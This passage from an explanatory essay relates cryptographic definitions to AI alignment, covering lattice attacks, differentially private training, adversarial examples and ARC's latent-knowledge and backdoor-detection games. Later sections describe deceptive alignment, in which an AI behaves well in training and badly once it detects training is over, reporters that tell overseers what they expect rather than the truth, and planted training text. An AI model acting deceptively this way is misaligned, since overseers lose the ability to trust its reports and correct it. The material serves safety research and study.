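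NTRU is the best evidence that lattice encryption did not need the theorem. It appeared in the same year as Ajtai's result, and its unstructured rivals became practical only by adopting a similar structure. In 2022 OpenSSH, the most widely used SSH program, began using a relative of NTRU in its default key exchange, though that relative had no worst-case proof. But theorists invented learning with errors while working on worst-case proofs. Without Ajtai's and Regev's work, the internet would probably still have lattice encryption, but cryptographers would have less reason to trust its choice of random problem.

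This supports slow theoretical work more than it supports worst-case research in alignment, where "worst case" means something different. Lattice theorists assume that some instances are hard for the attacker and prove from this that random instances are hard too, which is useful because users can choose their keys at random. Alignment theorists want a system that behaves well in the most harmful situation it may face, and developers can't choose that situation at random.

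### Attacks on lattices since 2024

In April 2024 Yilei Chen of Tsinghua University announced an efficient quantum algorithm for learning with errors. It applied only when the errors were very small relative to the modulus, which excluded Kyber. But through Regev's reduction it would have solved short-vector problems in every lattice to within a factor of about n^4.5, and nobody knew whether an improved version could break Kyber. Within eight days, Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick had each found a mistake in the last of the algorithm's nine steps, and Chen wrote that he did not know how to fix it.

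Regev had anticipated this kind of work. He wrote that anyone who doubts that learning with errors is hard can treat the reductions as a way to look for quantum algorithms for lattice problems, which was his original motivation. A reduction therefore gives attackers a reason to study the problem, since a fast solution would be a major discovery in its own right.

In late 2026 the AI developer Anthropic published new mathematics on the lattice problems behind the new encryption. According to Cloudflare's *Post-quantum cryptography is still safe* (2026), attacks based on this work would need quantum computers that do not exist and would run for longer than the life of the galaxy. Tom's Hardware reported that there had also been unfounded rumours of a break of RSA. Two days after publishing its assessment, Cloudflare (2026) moved its deadline for full post-quantum security from 2029 to 2027,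 citing AI-accelerated research. Most of the remaining work concerns the certificates that prove a website's identity, which still rely on older signatures.

As Cloudflare Radar's *Post-Quantum Encryption Worldwide* explains, Cloudflare uses a hybrid key exchange with browsers. It combines the lattice-based ML-KEM with an elliptic-curve exchange, so an attacker has to break both. If somebody found a fast attack on lattices, these connections would be as safe as they were before Cloudflare added ML-KEM.

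## Differential privacy: a guarantee for learned models

A hospital that publishes statistics wants everyone to be able to read the results but nobody to learn about a particular patient. Encryption doesn't solve this problem, because it hides a message from everyone except its recipient. Differential privacy is a mathematical definition of the hospital's goal, which cryptographers helped to write. Developers can train a large neural network that meets this definition without knowing what the network has learned, so differential privacy is the best evidence that a cryptographic style of definition can work for learned systems.

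### Why removing names was not enough

In the 1990s, Massachusetts released the hospital records of state employees with names removed but date of birth, sex and ZIP code left in. Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student, bought a voter list that listed the same details with names, and used it to find the governor's records.

Publishing only totals can also expose people. If a firm reports total pay of $840,000 for 12 employees in May and $765,000 for 11 in June, anyone who knows that Bob left can work out that he earned $75,000. In 2003 Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim showed that this problem is general. Suppose a database holds one secret bit for each of n people, and anyone may ask how many 1s there are in any group. Unless the answers contain errors of at least about √n, an efficient attacker can work out almost every bit.

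### The 2006 definition

Removing names protects people only if attackers have no list to match the records against. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2006), in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, proposed a definition that makes no assumption about what an attacker knows. Take two databases, x and x′, that differ in one person's entry, and let M(x) be what the system publishes from x, which must be partly random. For every such pair and every possible result t, the definition requires:

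Pr[M(x) = t] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) = t]

Whoever runs the system chooses ε (epsilon), and smaller values give more privacy.

Randomised response, a survey technique from the 1960s, shows what ε measures. An interviewer asks Bob whether he has ever driven drunk, and Bob tosses a coin in private. If it lands heads, he tells the truth. If it lands tails, he tosses again and says "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. If Bob has driven drunk, he says "yes" with probability ½ + ¼ = ¾. If he hasn't, he says "yes" with probability ¼. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so ε = ln 3, or about 1.1.

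The survey still gives useful results. If 400 out of 1,000 people say yes, about 250 of them say it because of their second toss. The other 150 are drunk drivers who told the truth. They make up about half of the drunk drivers surveyed, so there are about 300 in total.

Suppose the interviewer already thought there was a 10% chance that Bob had driven drunk, or odds of 1 to 9. After he says yes, the odds are 3 to 9, or a 25% chance. His answer can multiply her odds by at most 3, whatever she knew beforehand, because the factor depends only on his coins. This holds even if she knows everyone else's secrets and has unlimited computing power, so the guarantee needs no hardness assumption. Analysing the answer further can't raise the limit. *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the formal rule that no calculation on a private result weakens its guarantee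 unless it uses the data again.

Asking Bob the same question again does weaken the guarantee. If he answers twice with fresh coins, two yeses are nine times as likely if he has driven drunk as if he hasn't. The factors multiply, so the values of ε add up, and after ten answers the factor could be 59,049. Organisations therefore set a total for ε, called a privacy budget, and stop answering when they reach it.

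An organisation that already holds everyone's true answers can add random noise to the total instead. One person changes a count by at most 1, so Dwork and colleagues add noise with an average size of 1/ε. With ε = 0.1, a count is off by about 10 on average, whether it covers a village or a country.

The definition of differential privacy is modelled partly on semantic security, but it had to drop the requirement that leakage be negligible. You can turn any database of a thousand people into any other by changing one entry at a time. If each change had almost no effect on what the system published, a thousand changes would have little effect either, and the statistics would be useless because they would be nearly the same for every database.

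They also rejected measuring the leak by its average size. A system that publishes the full record of one of a thousand people, chosen at random, has only a 0.1% chance of exposing any given person, but it always exposes somebody. This system fails their definition for every ε, because Bob's true record can appear only if it is in the database.

The definition allows a study to reveal that smokers get heart disease, even if Bob's insurer knows he smokes and raises his premium as a result, because the study would almost certainly have found the same thing without Bob's data.

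### Training a network privately

A training procedure also takes in a database and produces a result, the trained model. Language models sometimes repeat passages of their training data word for word, so a model trained on private emails could reveal one.

In *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016) used a method called DP-SGD to limit each example's influence during training. They also considered adding noise to the finished network, but nobody has a tight bound on how much one example can change a network over a whole training run, and enough noise to cover the worst case would ruin the model.

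In ordinary training, a program takes a small group of examples and computes a gradient for each one, which is a list of numbers indicating how to adjust the network to do better on that example. It adjusts the network using the average and then repeats this with another group. DP-SGD changes the procedure as follows:

1. Pick a random group, giving each example the same small chance of inclusion.
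2. Compute each example's gradient separately.
3. Shorten any gradient longer than a fixed limit C. If C = 1, the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8), while (0.3, 0.4) stays as it is.
4. Add up the gradients, add random noise in proportion to C, and divide by the expected group size.
5. Adjust the network using the result, and add this step's privacy loss to a running total.

Because of step 3, even a very strange example can change the sum by at most C, and the noise in step 4 helps to hide a change of that size. The noise follows a bell curve, which has rare extreme values that can break the original bound, so DP-SGD uses a slightly weaker definition. For any set S of possible networks,

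Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ S] + δ

where δ should be smaller than one divided by the number of examples.

One of the paper's main contributions was a better way to calculate the total privacy loss. For a run of 10,000 steps that each use about 1% of the data, with noise four times as large as C and δ = 10⁻⁵, the best earlier theorem gives ε ≈ 9.34, which allows an attacker's odds to grow by a factor of about 11,000. Abadi and colleagues proved that ε ≈ 1.26 for the same run, which limits the factor to about 3.5. Their proof covers an attacker who has the finished network, knows how the training works, and may have supplied all the other examples.

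### The 2020 US census

Earlier US censuses gave exact counts for every block, and an occupied block has about 49 people on average. According to the Census Bureau's *Protecting the Confidentiality of the 2020 Census Redistricting Data* (2021), this precision was essentially what made it possible to reconstruct the data and identify people. In 2010 the bureau mainly relied on swapping some records between places, a method it later found ineffective against modern computers. For 2020 it switched to differential privacy.

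The first test releases used a total ε of 4 to 6, and users complained that the data were too inaccurate. The bureau raised the total to 12.2 in April 2021. In June it announced a total of 19.61 for the final redistricting data, with 17.14 for people and 2.47 for housing (Census Bureau, 2021). Taken at face value, an ε of 4.5 lets an attacker's odds grow by a factor of 90, 12.2 by about 200,000, and 19.61 by about 330 million.

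The demographer Steven Ruggles told News Center Maine that the inventors of differential privacy "regard such a high epsilon as pointless". The National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023) concluded that it is hard to know how much protection such a high value gives in practice. When the bureau announced the figure, its acting director, Ron Jarmin, said that the settings struck the best balance between privacy and usable data. In the bureau's defence, 19.61 is an upper limit on the total loss from all the redistricting tables, so an attacker may learn much less. The bureau could also publish the new system's code, whereas it had to keep the details of its swapping secret. But a guarantee that allows a factor of 330 million does little by itself to show that people's privacy is protected.

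In June 2026 the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) banned the Census Bureau from adding noise to any new statistics. The bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) cites concerns that noise made the figures less accurate and less trustworthy. To protect privacy, the bureau may now only reduce detail, for instance by grouping ages, or withhold figures. According to MTPR's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026), John Abowd, who led the switch to differential privacy as the bureau's chief scientist, expects this to reduce the detail drastically. The order does not dispute the mathematics of differential privacy. The definition let the bureau calculate how much accuracy it would lose at a given level of privacy, but people could still find that loss unacceptable.

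### VaultGemma

*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a Google language model with a billion parameters, trained from scratch with DP-SGD. Its ε is at most 2, which allows probabilities to differ by a factor of about 7.4, and its δ is at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Each of the 100,000 training steps used about 518,000 pieces of text, because averaging over so many reduces the effect of the noise.

The developers gave the model the first 50 tokens (words or parts of words) of about a million training passages and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They detected no memorised text, whereas every earlier Gemma model had repeated some.

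VaultGemma is much less capable than ordinary models. It answered 11% of the questions in a trivia test correctly, compared with 40% for Gemma 3, an ordinary Google model of the same size, and 6% for GPT-2, a slightly larger model from 2019. On easy science questions, VaultGemma scored 52%, Gemma 3 71% and GPT-2 51%. The developers estimate that private training is about five years behind ordinary training. Privacy may not explain the whole gap with Gemma 3, since VaultGemma used the data and design of the older Gemma 2.

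*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) measured what share of language models' claims were factual. On science topics, the differentially private VaultGemma averaged 39.5%, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 and 39.1% for GPT-2. Some loss of factual accuracy is unavoidable, because a model that hardly depends on any single passage can't reliably repeat a fact that appears in only one. DP-SGD also shortens the gradients of unusual examples, which may explain why it can amplify bias, a problem described in *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025).

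A model can lose less performance when privacy protection covers less of its training data. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026) describes a way to train models on people's preferences between answers while protecting only those preferences. In its tests, the method performed comparably to ordinary training.

### What counts as one person, and bugs

VaultGemma's guarantee covers single sequences of 1,024 tokens, but people usually think of privacy as covering everything about them. Its developers sampled some documents up to seven times, and the guarantee treats repeated sequences as separate. For a sequence that appears seven times, the bound on ε rises from 2 to 14, which allows the probability of an output to change by a factor of 1.2 million. If Bob's phone number is on a hundred websites, the guarantee gives it no useful protection.

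A fact can appear on a hundred websites and still be private, as when a stalker keeps reposting someone's address. To cover repeated facts, developers can choose a different unit for the guarantee. Google, for example, has trained phone keyboard models with a guarantee that covers all of a user's typing, but this is harder with web text, where nobody knows which pages are about the same person.

The program may also differ from the one the proof describes, as happened with SSH and Bluetooth. Abadi and colleagues assumed that each example is picked independently, but noted that programs usually shuffle the data and split it into batches. VaultGemma's developers used a sampling method that Abadi and colleagues' analysis covers.

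Researchers look for bugs by playing the attacker. They train many models with a particular example and many without it, then test whether they can tell the two groups apart. If a developer claims ε = 1 and δ is tiny, a test should flag models trained with the example at most about 2.7 times as often as the others. If it flags 60% of the models trained with the example and 10% of the others, it flags the first group six times as often, so with enough models, the claim must be false. *Adversary Instantiation* (2021) used attacks to find lower bounds on the leakage from private training. In 2022 Florian Tramèr and colleagues audited an open-source program for private training and found, with near certainty, that it did not provide the claimed privacy. Passing an audit does not prove that a privacy claim is true.

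### What else a training procedure could guarantee

Differential privacy is a property of the training procedure. Nobody can tell from a finished network whether it is private, since ordinary training could have produced the same weights. The proof depends only on the limit on each gradient, the added noise and how examples are picked, so it holds whatever the network learns. Proving that a particular network never reveals a password would require reasoning about millions or billions of weights that nobody designed. Christiano wanted a training method that is safe whatever large networks turn out to learn, and DP-SGD achieves this for one narrow kind of harm.

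Some alignment goals also involve limiting the influence of particular data. Developers may want to stop a single rater from shaping a model's values, or an attacker from planting text that teaches it a harmful habit. Suppose one training run in a million would produce the habit without the planted text. With VaultGemma's ε of 2, one planted sequence can raise this to at most about seven in a million. With seven planted sequences, the bound exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing.

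Honesty is harder to express in this way because differential privacy only compares training runs. A procedure that produces the same deceptive model whatever data it receives meets the definition perfectly, with ε = 0. Alignment researchers would need a procedure that very probably produces an honest model, and they would first have to define honesty. They would also need a measurable quantity to limit during training. DP-SGD limits an example's influence by capping the length of its gradient, which a program can measure without understanding the example, but nobody has found a comparable quantity for deception.

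## Adversarial examples: a clear threat model without secure defences

A cryptographic style of definition worked for learned systems in differential privacy. The main case where it has not worked is research on adversarial examples, which are inputs that somebody has altered slightly so that a learned system gets them wrong. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk to alignment researchers, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini showed a photograph of a tabby cat that a leading image classifier had recognised with 88% confidence. After a change that people can hardly see, the classifier was 99% confident that the photograph showed guacamole.

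Carlini granted that this is not a real threat. Researchers studied the problem because it is simple to state and points to a general weakness in learned systems. He said they had written over nine thousand papers about it in ten years and made very limited progress.

### The allowed change

The standard test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats, horses and trucks. Each one has 32 × 32 pixels with a red, a green and a blue value, so a program stores it as a list x of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. The attacker adds a second list, δ (delta). Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, give the usual limit on what she may add:

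‖δ‖∞ ≤ 8/255, which means that |δᵢ| ≤ 8/255 for every i

Digital photographs usually record the brightness of each colour as a whole number from 0 to 255, and the attacker may change each value by up to 8. If a green value is 120, she can make it anything from 112 to 128. With 17 choices for each of 3,072 values, one photograph has about 10³⁷⁸⁰ allowed versions.

The attacker wins if the classifier f mislabels any of them. Robust accuracy is the share of photographs on which she cannot win:

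Robust accuracy = Pr[f(x + δ) = y for every allowed δ]

Here x is a random test photograph and y is its correct label. Like the definition of a one-way function, this definition is worst-case about the attacker and average-case about the input. The attacker knows all the classifier's parameters. Researchers have therefore specified what the attacker can see and do and what counts as success, which is everything cryptographers require of a threat model.

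Nobody can check 10³⁷⁸⁰ versions of a photograph, so researchers attack the classifier as well as they can and count the photographs on which the attacks fail. This gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy, because a better attack can lower it.

### The record of defences

In *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017), Warren He and colleagues found that combining several weak defences gave little more protection than the individual defences. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Anish Athalye, Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences from one leading conference. Seven relied on an effect that blocks common attacks but leaves the classifier vulnerable to others. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen more, whose inventors had already tried to test them with attacks adapted to each defence.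 Carlini's slides for a later talk, *Adversarially (non-)Robust Machine Learning* (2021), put the remaining accuracy at roughly 0%.

Adversarial training has held up better. The developer alters the training photographs as an attacker would and trains the classifier to label them correctly anyway. Carlini (2019) listed its drawbacks at the time: it needed small images, worked only against tiny changes, made training 10 to 50 times slower, and even then worked only half the time. It has improved since. RobustBench, a public ranking of defences, gives these figures for CIFAR-10 as of April 2026:

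| Classifier | Correct on unaltered photographs | Correct under the best known attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Best from 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Best overall, from 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Carlini told the alignment researchers that progress had stopped in 2020. It would be fairer to say that it slowed, since the best result rose by 22 points in the two years before that and by about 8 in the four years after. The ranking has no entries from after 2024, so researchers may have moved on to other problems. On a harder version of the test with 100 classes, the best figure in RobustBench is 42.66%.

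Bartoldson and colleagues, who trained the best classifier, estimate that people would score 90.46%. Three team members correctly labelled about 64% of the 2,629 altered photographs that the classifier got wrong, and the estimate assumes they would have labelled the other 7,371 correctly. It also doesn't measure how well people would resist attacks aimed at them, because the attack targeted the classifier. The team judged that 727 of the altered photographs no longer fitted their labels, so no classifier should be expected to get them right. Without those, the classifier scores 79% and people about 96%. The team calculated that reaching human level with 2024 methods would take about 3,000 years of computing on 25,000 high-end chips.

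Defended classifiers are also less accurate when nobody is attacking. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) found that the 98 defended classifiers in the CIFAR-10 ranking correctly label 87.5% of unaltered photographs on average. The best ordinary classifier gets 99.5%, so the defended ones make about 25 times as many mistakes. About a third of the 12-point gap comes from differences in design. Compared with ordinary classifiers of the same or a similar design, the defended ones are 7.6 percentage points less accurate.

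*A perspective on AI safety* argues that defences for language models can also look convincing until an attacker adapts to them.

### A defence with a proof

Randomised smoothing is a defence that no future attack can break within its stated limits. The defender makes many copies of a photograph x, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, runs an ordinary classifier f on all of them, and returns the most common label. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) writes the smoothed classifier's output as the label c that maximises Pr[f(x + noise) = c].

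Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that its answer stays the same for every change δ shorter than

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

The length of δ is the square root of the sum of its squared values. p_A is the probability of the most common label, and p_B is the probability of the runner-up. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area under the curve to its left. If σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, then Φ⁻¹(p_A) = 2.326 and Φ⁻¹(p_B) = −2.326, so R = 0.25 × 4.652, or about 1.16.

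Suppose a flat boundary separates the photographs that the ordinary classifier calls "cat" from all others. If 99% of a photograph's noisy copies land on the cat side, the original must be 2.326 standard deviations from the boundary. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, so that distance is 2.326 × 0.5 = 1.16. If the photograph is moved by no more than this distance, at least half of its noisy copies still land on the cat side, so "cat" wins the vote. Cohen and colleagues' theorem implies that no other shape of boundary is worse for the defender.

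The proof uses only the noise and the two probabilities, so, like the proof for private training, it holds regardless of what the network has learned. Mathias Lécuyer and colleagues had earlier derived a looser guarantee from differential privacy.

With this method, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% accuracy for changes shorter than 0.5 on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in a thousand classes. For 49% of the test photographs, the smoothed classifier gave the right label and no such change could alter it. A change of length 0.5 could move a single colour value by 127 levels or, spread evenly over a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, move each value by only a third of a level.

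Even the radius of 1.16 from the example is too small to cover the standard CIFAR-10 attack, which can move all 3,072 values by 8 levels, a change of length 1.74. Adding a black sticker of 10 × 10 pixels to a white wall makes a change of length 17. The certificate also shows only that the label won't change within the radius, so the label may still be wrong.

The guarantee is also probabilistic, because the defender has to estimate p_A from a sample. If the classifier labels all of 688 noisy copies "cat", she can be 99.9% confident that p_A is at least 0.99. Doubling the radius with the same noise would require p_A to be about 0.999998, and she would need over four million copies to be equally confident. She could double σ instead, but the extra noise makes photographs harder to recognise.

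*An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) surveys later methods that combine smoothing with adversarial training to certify robustness to larger changes, or use other kinds of noise to cover different sets of changes. It also mentions a series of negative results about smoothing.

Researchers can also prove robustness against the standard CIFAR-10 attack directly. One network in RobustBench's ranking has a proven robust accuracy of 32.24%, and the best known attack reduces its accuracy to 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy is known to within 0.4 percentage points. But the network labels only 44.73% of unaltered photographs correctly, which makes it useless for most purposes.

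### What a cipher has that a classifier lacks

In his slides, Carlini borrows a comparison with cryptography from Evans (2018), *Is "adversarial examples" an Adversarial Example?*. An attacker who guesses a 128-bit key has a 2⁻¹²⁸ chance of being right, and cryptographers call the cipher broken if she can raise that chance to 2⁻¹²⁷. For ordinary computer systems, Carlini puts the two figures at 2⁻³² and 2⁻²⁰. For machine learning, he puts the attacker's chance against a good defence at 2⁻¹, or one half, and people call the defence broken when she always succeeds. Even the best classifier in RobustBench's ranking fails on 26% of photographs, or about 2⁻².

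A cipher's advantage comes from its secret key. Each extra bit adds almost no work for Alice but doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try. A classifier's owner has no such secret, because the standard threat model assumes the attacker knows the whole classifier. Hiding the classifier would help much less than a key does, because the right label for a photograph of a cat can't depend on a secret and anyone who uses the classifier can see its answers. Evans presented results for ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers in which attackers who could only submit photographs and see the output needed about 60,000 attempts on average. That is roughly 2¹⁶ attempts, compared with 2¹²⁸ possible keys for a cipher with a 128-bit key.

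The attacker also has the harder job in RSA, because she has to factor n, whereas the defender of a classifier has to show that none of 10³⁷⁸⁰ versions of a photograph will fool it, and the attacker needs to find only one that does.

AES has no general proof of security either, so the lack of one does not fully explain the difference. In Cognitive Revolution's *The Adversarial Mind*, a 2025 podcast interview, Carlini described how cryptographers arrived at AES through some twenty years of finding attacks and changing designs to stop them. He thought the same process might work for machine learning but would be harder, because people want a classifier to be useful first and secure second, whereas a cipher only has to resist attack. A cipher's designer can scramble a message as thoroughly as she likes, since anyone with the key can reverse it, but a classifier has to preserve the features that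 make an image recognizable as a cat.

### A precise definition of the wrong thing

Researchers may also have defined the problem badly. Evans made three objections to the small-change definition. Every classifier has adversarial examples by this definition, because some inputs always lie close to the boundary between two classes. Limiting the attacker to small changes is unnatural, since someone who wants to fool a camera can use a sticker or a different photograph. The definition also counts all mistakes equally, even though mistaking a stop sign for a speed limit sign is worse than mistaking a cat for a dog.

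Bartoldson and colleagues' results support another objection to the rule. It allows changes that stop people recognising a horse, but forbids brightening a whole photograph by 9 levels, which hardly anyone would notice.

For malicious software, Evans preferred a definition based on behaviour. The attacker wins if her program still does its damage and the detector classifies it as harmless, however different it looks from the original. Researchers can check whether the program still does its damage by running it on an isolated computer. For photographs, the equivalent check is to ask people what they see, which nobody can write as a formula.

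Carlini concluded in 2021 that the field was where cryptography had been before Claude Shannon gave secrecy a mathematical definition in the 1940s. Researchers had an exact definition of robustness and built a large field on it, but the definition covered only a small part of what people wanted from a classifier, and researchers could not build classifiers that met it. This complicates the lesson from encryption, where exact definitions contributed much of the progress.

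### Carlini's warning to alignment researchers

Carlini thinks alignment researchers have a harder problem. He can tell within two days whether a defence for an image classifier works, but he doubts that anyone can do the same for a language model, partly because nobody has a formula for deciding whether an answer explains how to build a bomb. He told his audience that they were "going to lose" if their problem included adversarial examples as a special case, and advised them to choose problems that didn't.

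Some alignment researchers worry more about accidents than about attackers. Carlini answered that what an attacker can do is a good estimate of the worst case, since anything an attacker cannot cause deliberately will not happen by chance. But random noise rarely fools a classifier, even when a carefully chosen change of the same size would, so a classifier that attackers can fool may still be safe to use where there are no attackers.

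However, an AI system can search for such inputs without any human attacker, as in Christiano's example of the staged camera footage. If the model that predicts people's ratings has errors like those of an image classifier, a powerful enough search for highly rated plans will tend to find those errors. Worst-case theorists are right to take this seriously, but the history of image classifiers gives them little reason to expect to build a rating model without such errors.

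In the 2025 interview, Carlini's median prediction was that models would stay about as easy to fool, and that people would have to build systems that tolerate mistakes. For example, ordinary software around an AI agent could stop it from typing into a password box, even if an attacker had persuaded the model to do so. He added that this would fail on a website that builds its password box in a way the software does not recognise.

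## Eliciting latent knowledge and backdoor detection as games

If a powerful search can find plans that fool the people who rate them, one remedy is to ask the AI system what it has worked out about those plans. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, set out the problem of getting this information from the system and approached it through an informal game. ARC's researchers later turned a related problem into a formal game and proved theorems about it. Their work is a direct attempt to replace stories about alignment with definitions, as cryptographers had done for secrecy.

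### The SmartVault

The report's example is the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond. It has a camera and too many sensors and motors for a person to operate, so an AI system operates it. As in Christiano's earlier example of staged camera footage, a learned model forecasts what the camera would show after each possible series of actions, and the system searches for actions whose predicted footage people would rate highly. The report calls this model the predictor.

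A series of actions might swap the diamond for a convincing fake. To correctly predict that the camera will still show a diamond, the predictor has to represent the swap somewhere in its calculations. Christiano and colleagues call such information latent knowledge. They want to train a reporter, an extra output attached to the same network, to truthfully answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

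### A round of the game

A builder proposes a way to train the reporter, and a breaker looks for a case in which it fails. The opening round goes like this:

1. The builder suggests training on easy questions. A weak AI system runs the vault, so any tampering is obvious, and people label each scene. The builder hopes that a reporter trained to match these labels will stay honest when the scenes get harder.
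2. The breaker describes a test case. The predictor uses a Bayes net, which is a diagram of linked facts with rules for how each one affects the probability of others. It has an entry for what is at every position in the room. People use a different Bayes net, with an entry for where the diamond is.
3. The builder describes the reporter she wants, the direct translator. It goes through the predictor's positions, finds the diamond and answers accordingly.
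4. The breaker describes a reporter that training might produce instead, the human simulator. It looks only at the actions and the footage, and gives the answer that a person who saw them would give.
5. The builder may argue that this story is impossible, or that training would favour the direct translator.

| Scene | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
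|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief visibly carries it off | No | No |
| A perfect fake replaces it | No | Yes |

The training data contains only scenes like those in the top two rows, so both reporters have the same loss, which is the measure of error that training reduces. The builder has no argument that training would pick the honest reporter, so she loses the round. If the people who label the scenes sometimes make mistakes, the human simulator has the lower loss, because it copies those mistakes.

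Next, the builder asks a person to run the vault and try to fool other people. That person knows what they did, so their labels are correct even where an observer would be wrong. The breaker responds with a reporter that reasons from the footage as well as any person could, such as by checking each of the hundred software flaws a person might exploit. This reporter fails only when a plan depends on something no person understands.

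The builder then gives people AI assistants to teach them new science. But training a network may discover facts with much less computing power than any process that explains them to people. Since the solution can use only slightly more computing power than the unsafe system, people might still not understand some of what the predictor has learned.

In a later counterexample, the most accurate model of the world has no entries for familiar things such as diamonds and robbers. People then can't tell which of its patterns to look at. Christiano and colleagues call this problem ontology identification and made it a main focus of their research.

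### Who decides the winner

The game that defines secrecy for encryption fixes what the adversary receives, how long she may compute and how often she must guess correctly. The rules for eliciting latent knowledge are looser. The breaker has to argue that the model understands the question, that its answer is plainly wrong, and that it has the information to answer correctly. Christiano and colleagues chose questions about diamonds because people can agree on which answers are wrong.

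None of these conditions has a formula, and the rules don't mention probability. A test case counts however unlikely it is, as long as it is logically consistent and physically possible. The players also leave most details vague, expecting that they could fill them in if necessary, as a mathematician expects to be able to complete an informal proof.

The same researchers can play both sides, so they also judge when a story is plausible enough. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, told Christiano that one objection seemed to defeat every proposal. The objection was that nobody can fully control what a system learns, so it might do something terrible in a situation nobody had considered. Christiano replied that he starts from roughly that story, then adds details about what the system learned and why this leads to harm, until the story contradicts itself or seems plausible enough. Shah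 said he did not feel able to do this himself because it takes so much intuition. Rogaway could check his attack on dual counter mode against a definition, so he did not need to share anyone's intuition to break it.

Parts of the problem can be made exact. *How to do theoretical research, a personal perspective*, an account of this style of work by someone who took part in it, reduces the vault to logic. Let d mean that the diamond is there, and let h₁ and h₂ mean that somebody has hacked camera 1 or camera 2. Each camera shows a diamond if the diamond is there or the camera has been hacked:

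camera 1 = d OR h₁

camera 2 = d OR h₂

Here d stands out because it affects both cameras. But if a single hack h also affects both, each formula becomes d OR h. Swapping d and h leaves the formulas unchanged, so no program can determine from them alone which letter represents the diamond. A real predictor may contain more structure that distinguishes the two, and the researcher's next job is to find it.

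In December 2021, Christiano and colleagues were optimistic that by the end of 2022 they would either be much closer to a solution or understand much better what makes the problem difficult. *How to do theoretical research* describes most of the proposals in their report as "potshots". The researchers had thought one of them might work. None of them did, but the failures gave the researchers a better idea of the main difficulties.

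### A formal game about backdoors

A backdoor is a hidden change that makes a model behave differently on particular inputs, called triggers. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which an AI system behaves well during training but badly once it detects signs that training is over. The well-behaved system corresponds to the original model, the deceptive system to the model with a backdoor, and the sign that training is over to the trigger. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* explains that this analogy treats the training process as an adversary.

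The game uses a class F of functions that output 0 or 1:

1. The attacker chooses a probability distribution over inputs and an original function f from F.
2. Chance picks a trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a second function f* from F. It must differ from f on x*, but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, each half the time, and has to say which.

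The trigger has to be random because of the same kind of symmetry as in the hacked cameras. If the attacker could choose the trigger, she could take two functions that differ on a single input and call either one the original and the other the backdoored version.

The attacker also has to commit to f before she knows the trigger x*. Otherwise f could output 1 only on x*, and f* could output 1 only on some other random input. In both cases the defender would almost always see a function that outputs 1 on a single input, along with an input on which it outputs 0, so she could only guess which case she was in.

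How well the defender can do depends on the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of F, the size of the largest set of inputs that the functions in F can label in every possible way. Suppose F contains every spam filter that blocks messages longer than some limit and lets the rest through. For any one message, some filter in F blocks it and another lets it through. But with two messages, no filter in F blocks the shorter one and lets the longer one through, so the VC dimension is 1. The VC dimension of a neural network is similar to its number of parameters.

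If the defender has unlimited computing power, her best guaranteed chance of winning is

max(½, 1 − Θ(VC(F) × ε))

where Θ hides a constant factor. She is nearly certain to win if ε is much smaller than 1/VC(F).

Suppose the VC dimension is 1,000 and the backdoor changes one output in a million. The defender runs the function she was given on about 200,000 random inputs and uses the results to predict its output on the suspicious input. She repeats this many times with fresh random inputs and takes the majority prediction. If that differs from the function's actual output on the suspicious input, she reports a backdoor.

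Fewer than one sample in five contains an input on which f and f* differ. In the other samples, the examples are the same as if they came from f, and the prediction is wrong at most 1,000/200,000 = 0.5% of the time on average. The majority therefore nearly always agrees with f, and her chance of losing is provably at most about 1.5%.

If the backdoor may change one output in a thousand, the attacker can force the defender to guess. The attacker picks 1,000 inputs that the functions in F can label in every possible way, labels them at random, and flips the trigger's label. Because the labels are random, the defender cannot tell the flipped label from the others.

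ARC doubts that the defence would work on a deceptive system, even though ε is probably small, since training would expose a system that often differed from an honest one. The vote succeeds because fresh samples rarely contain the random trigger, whereas a deceptive system would choose when to misbehave by reasoning about whether it was still in training. New models trained to imitate it might also become deceptive.

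### When the defender has limited time

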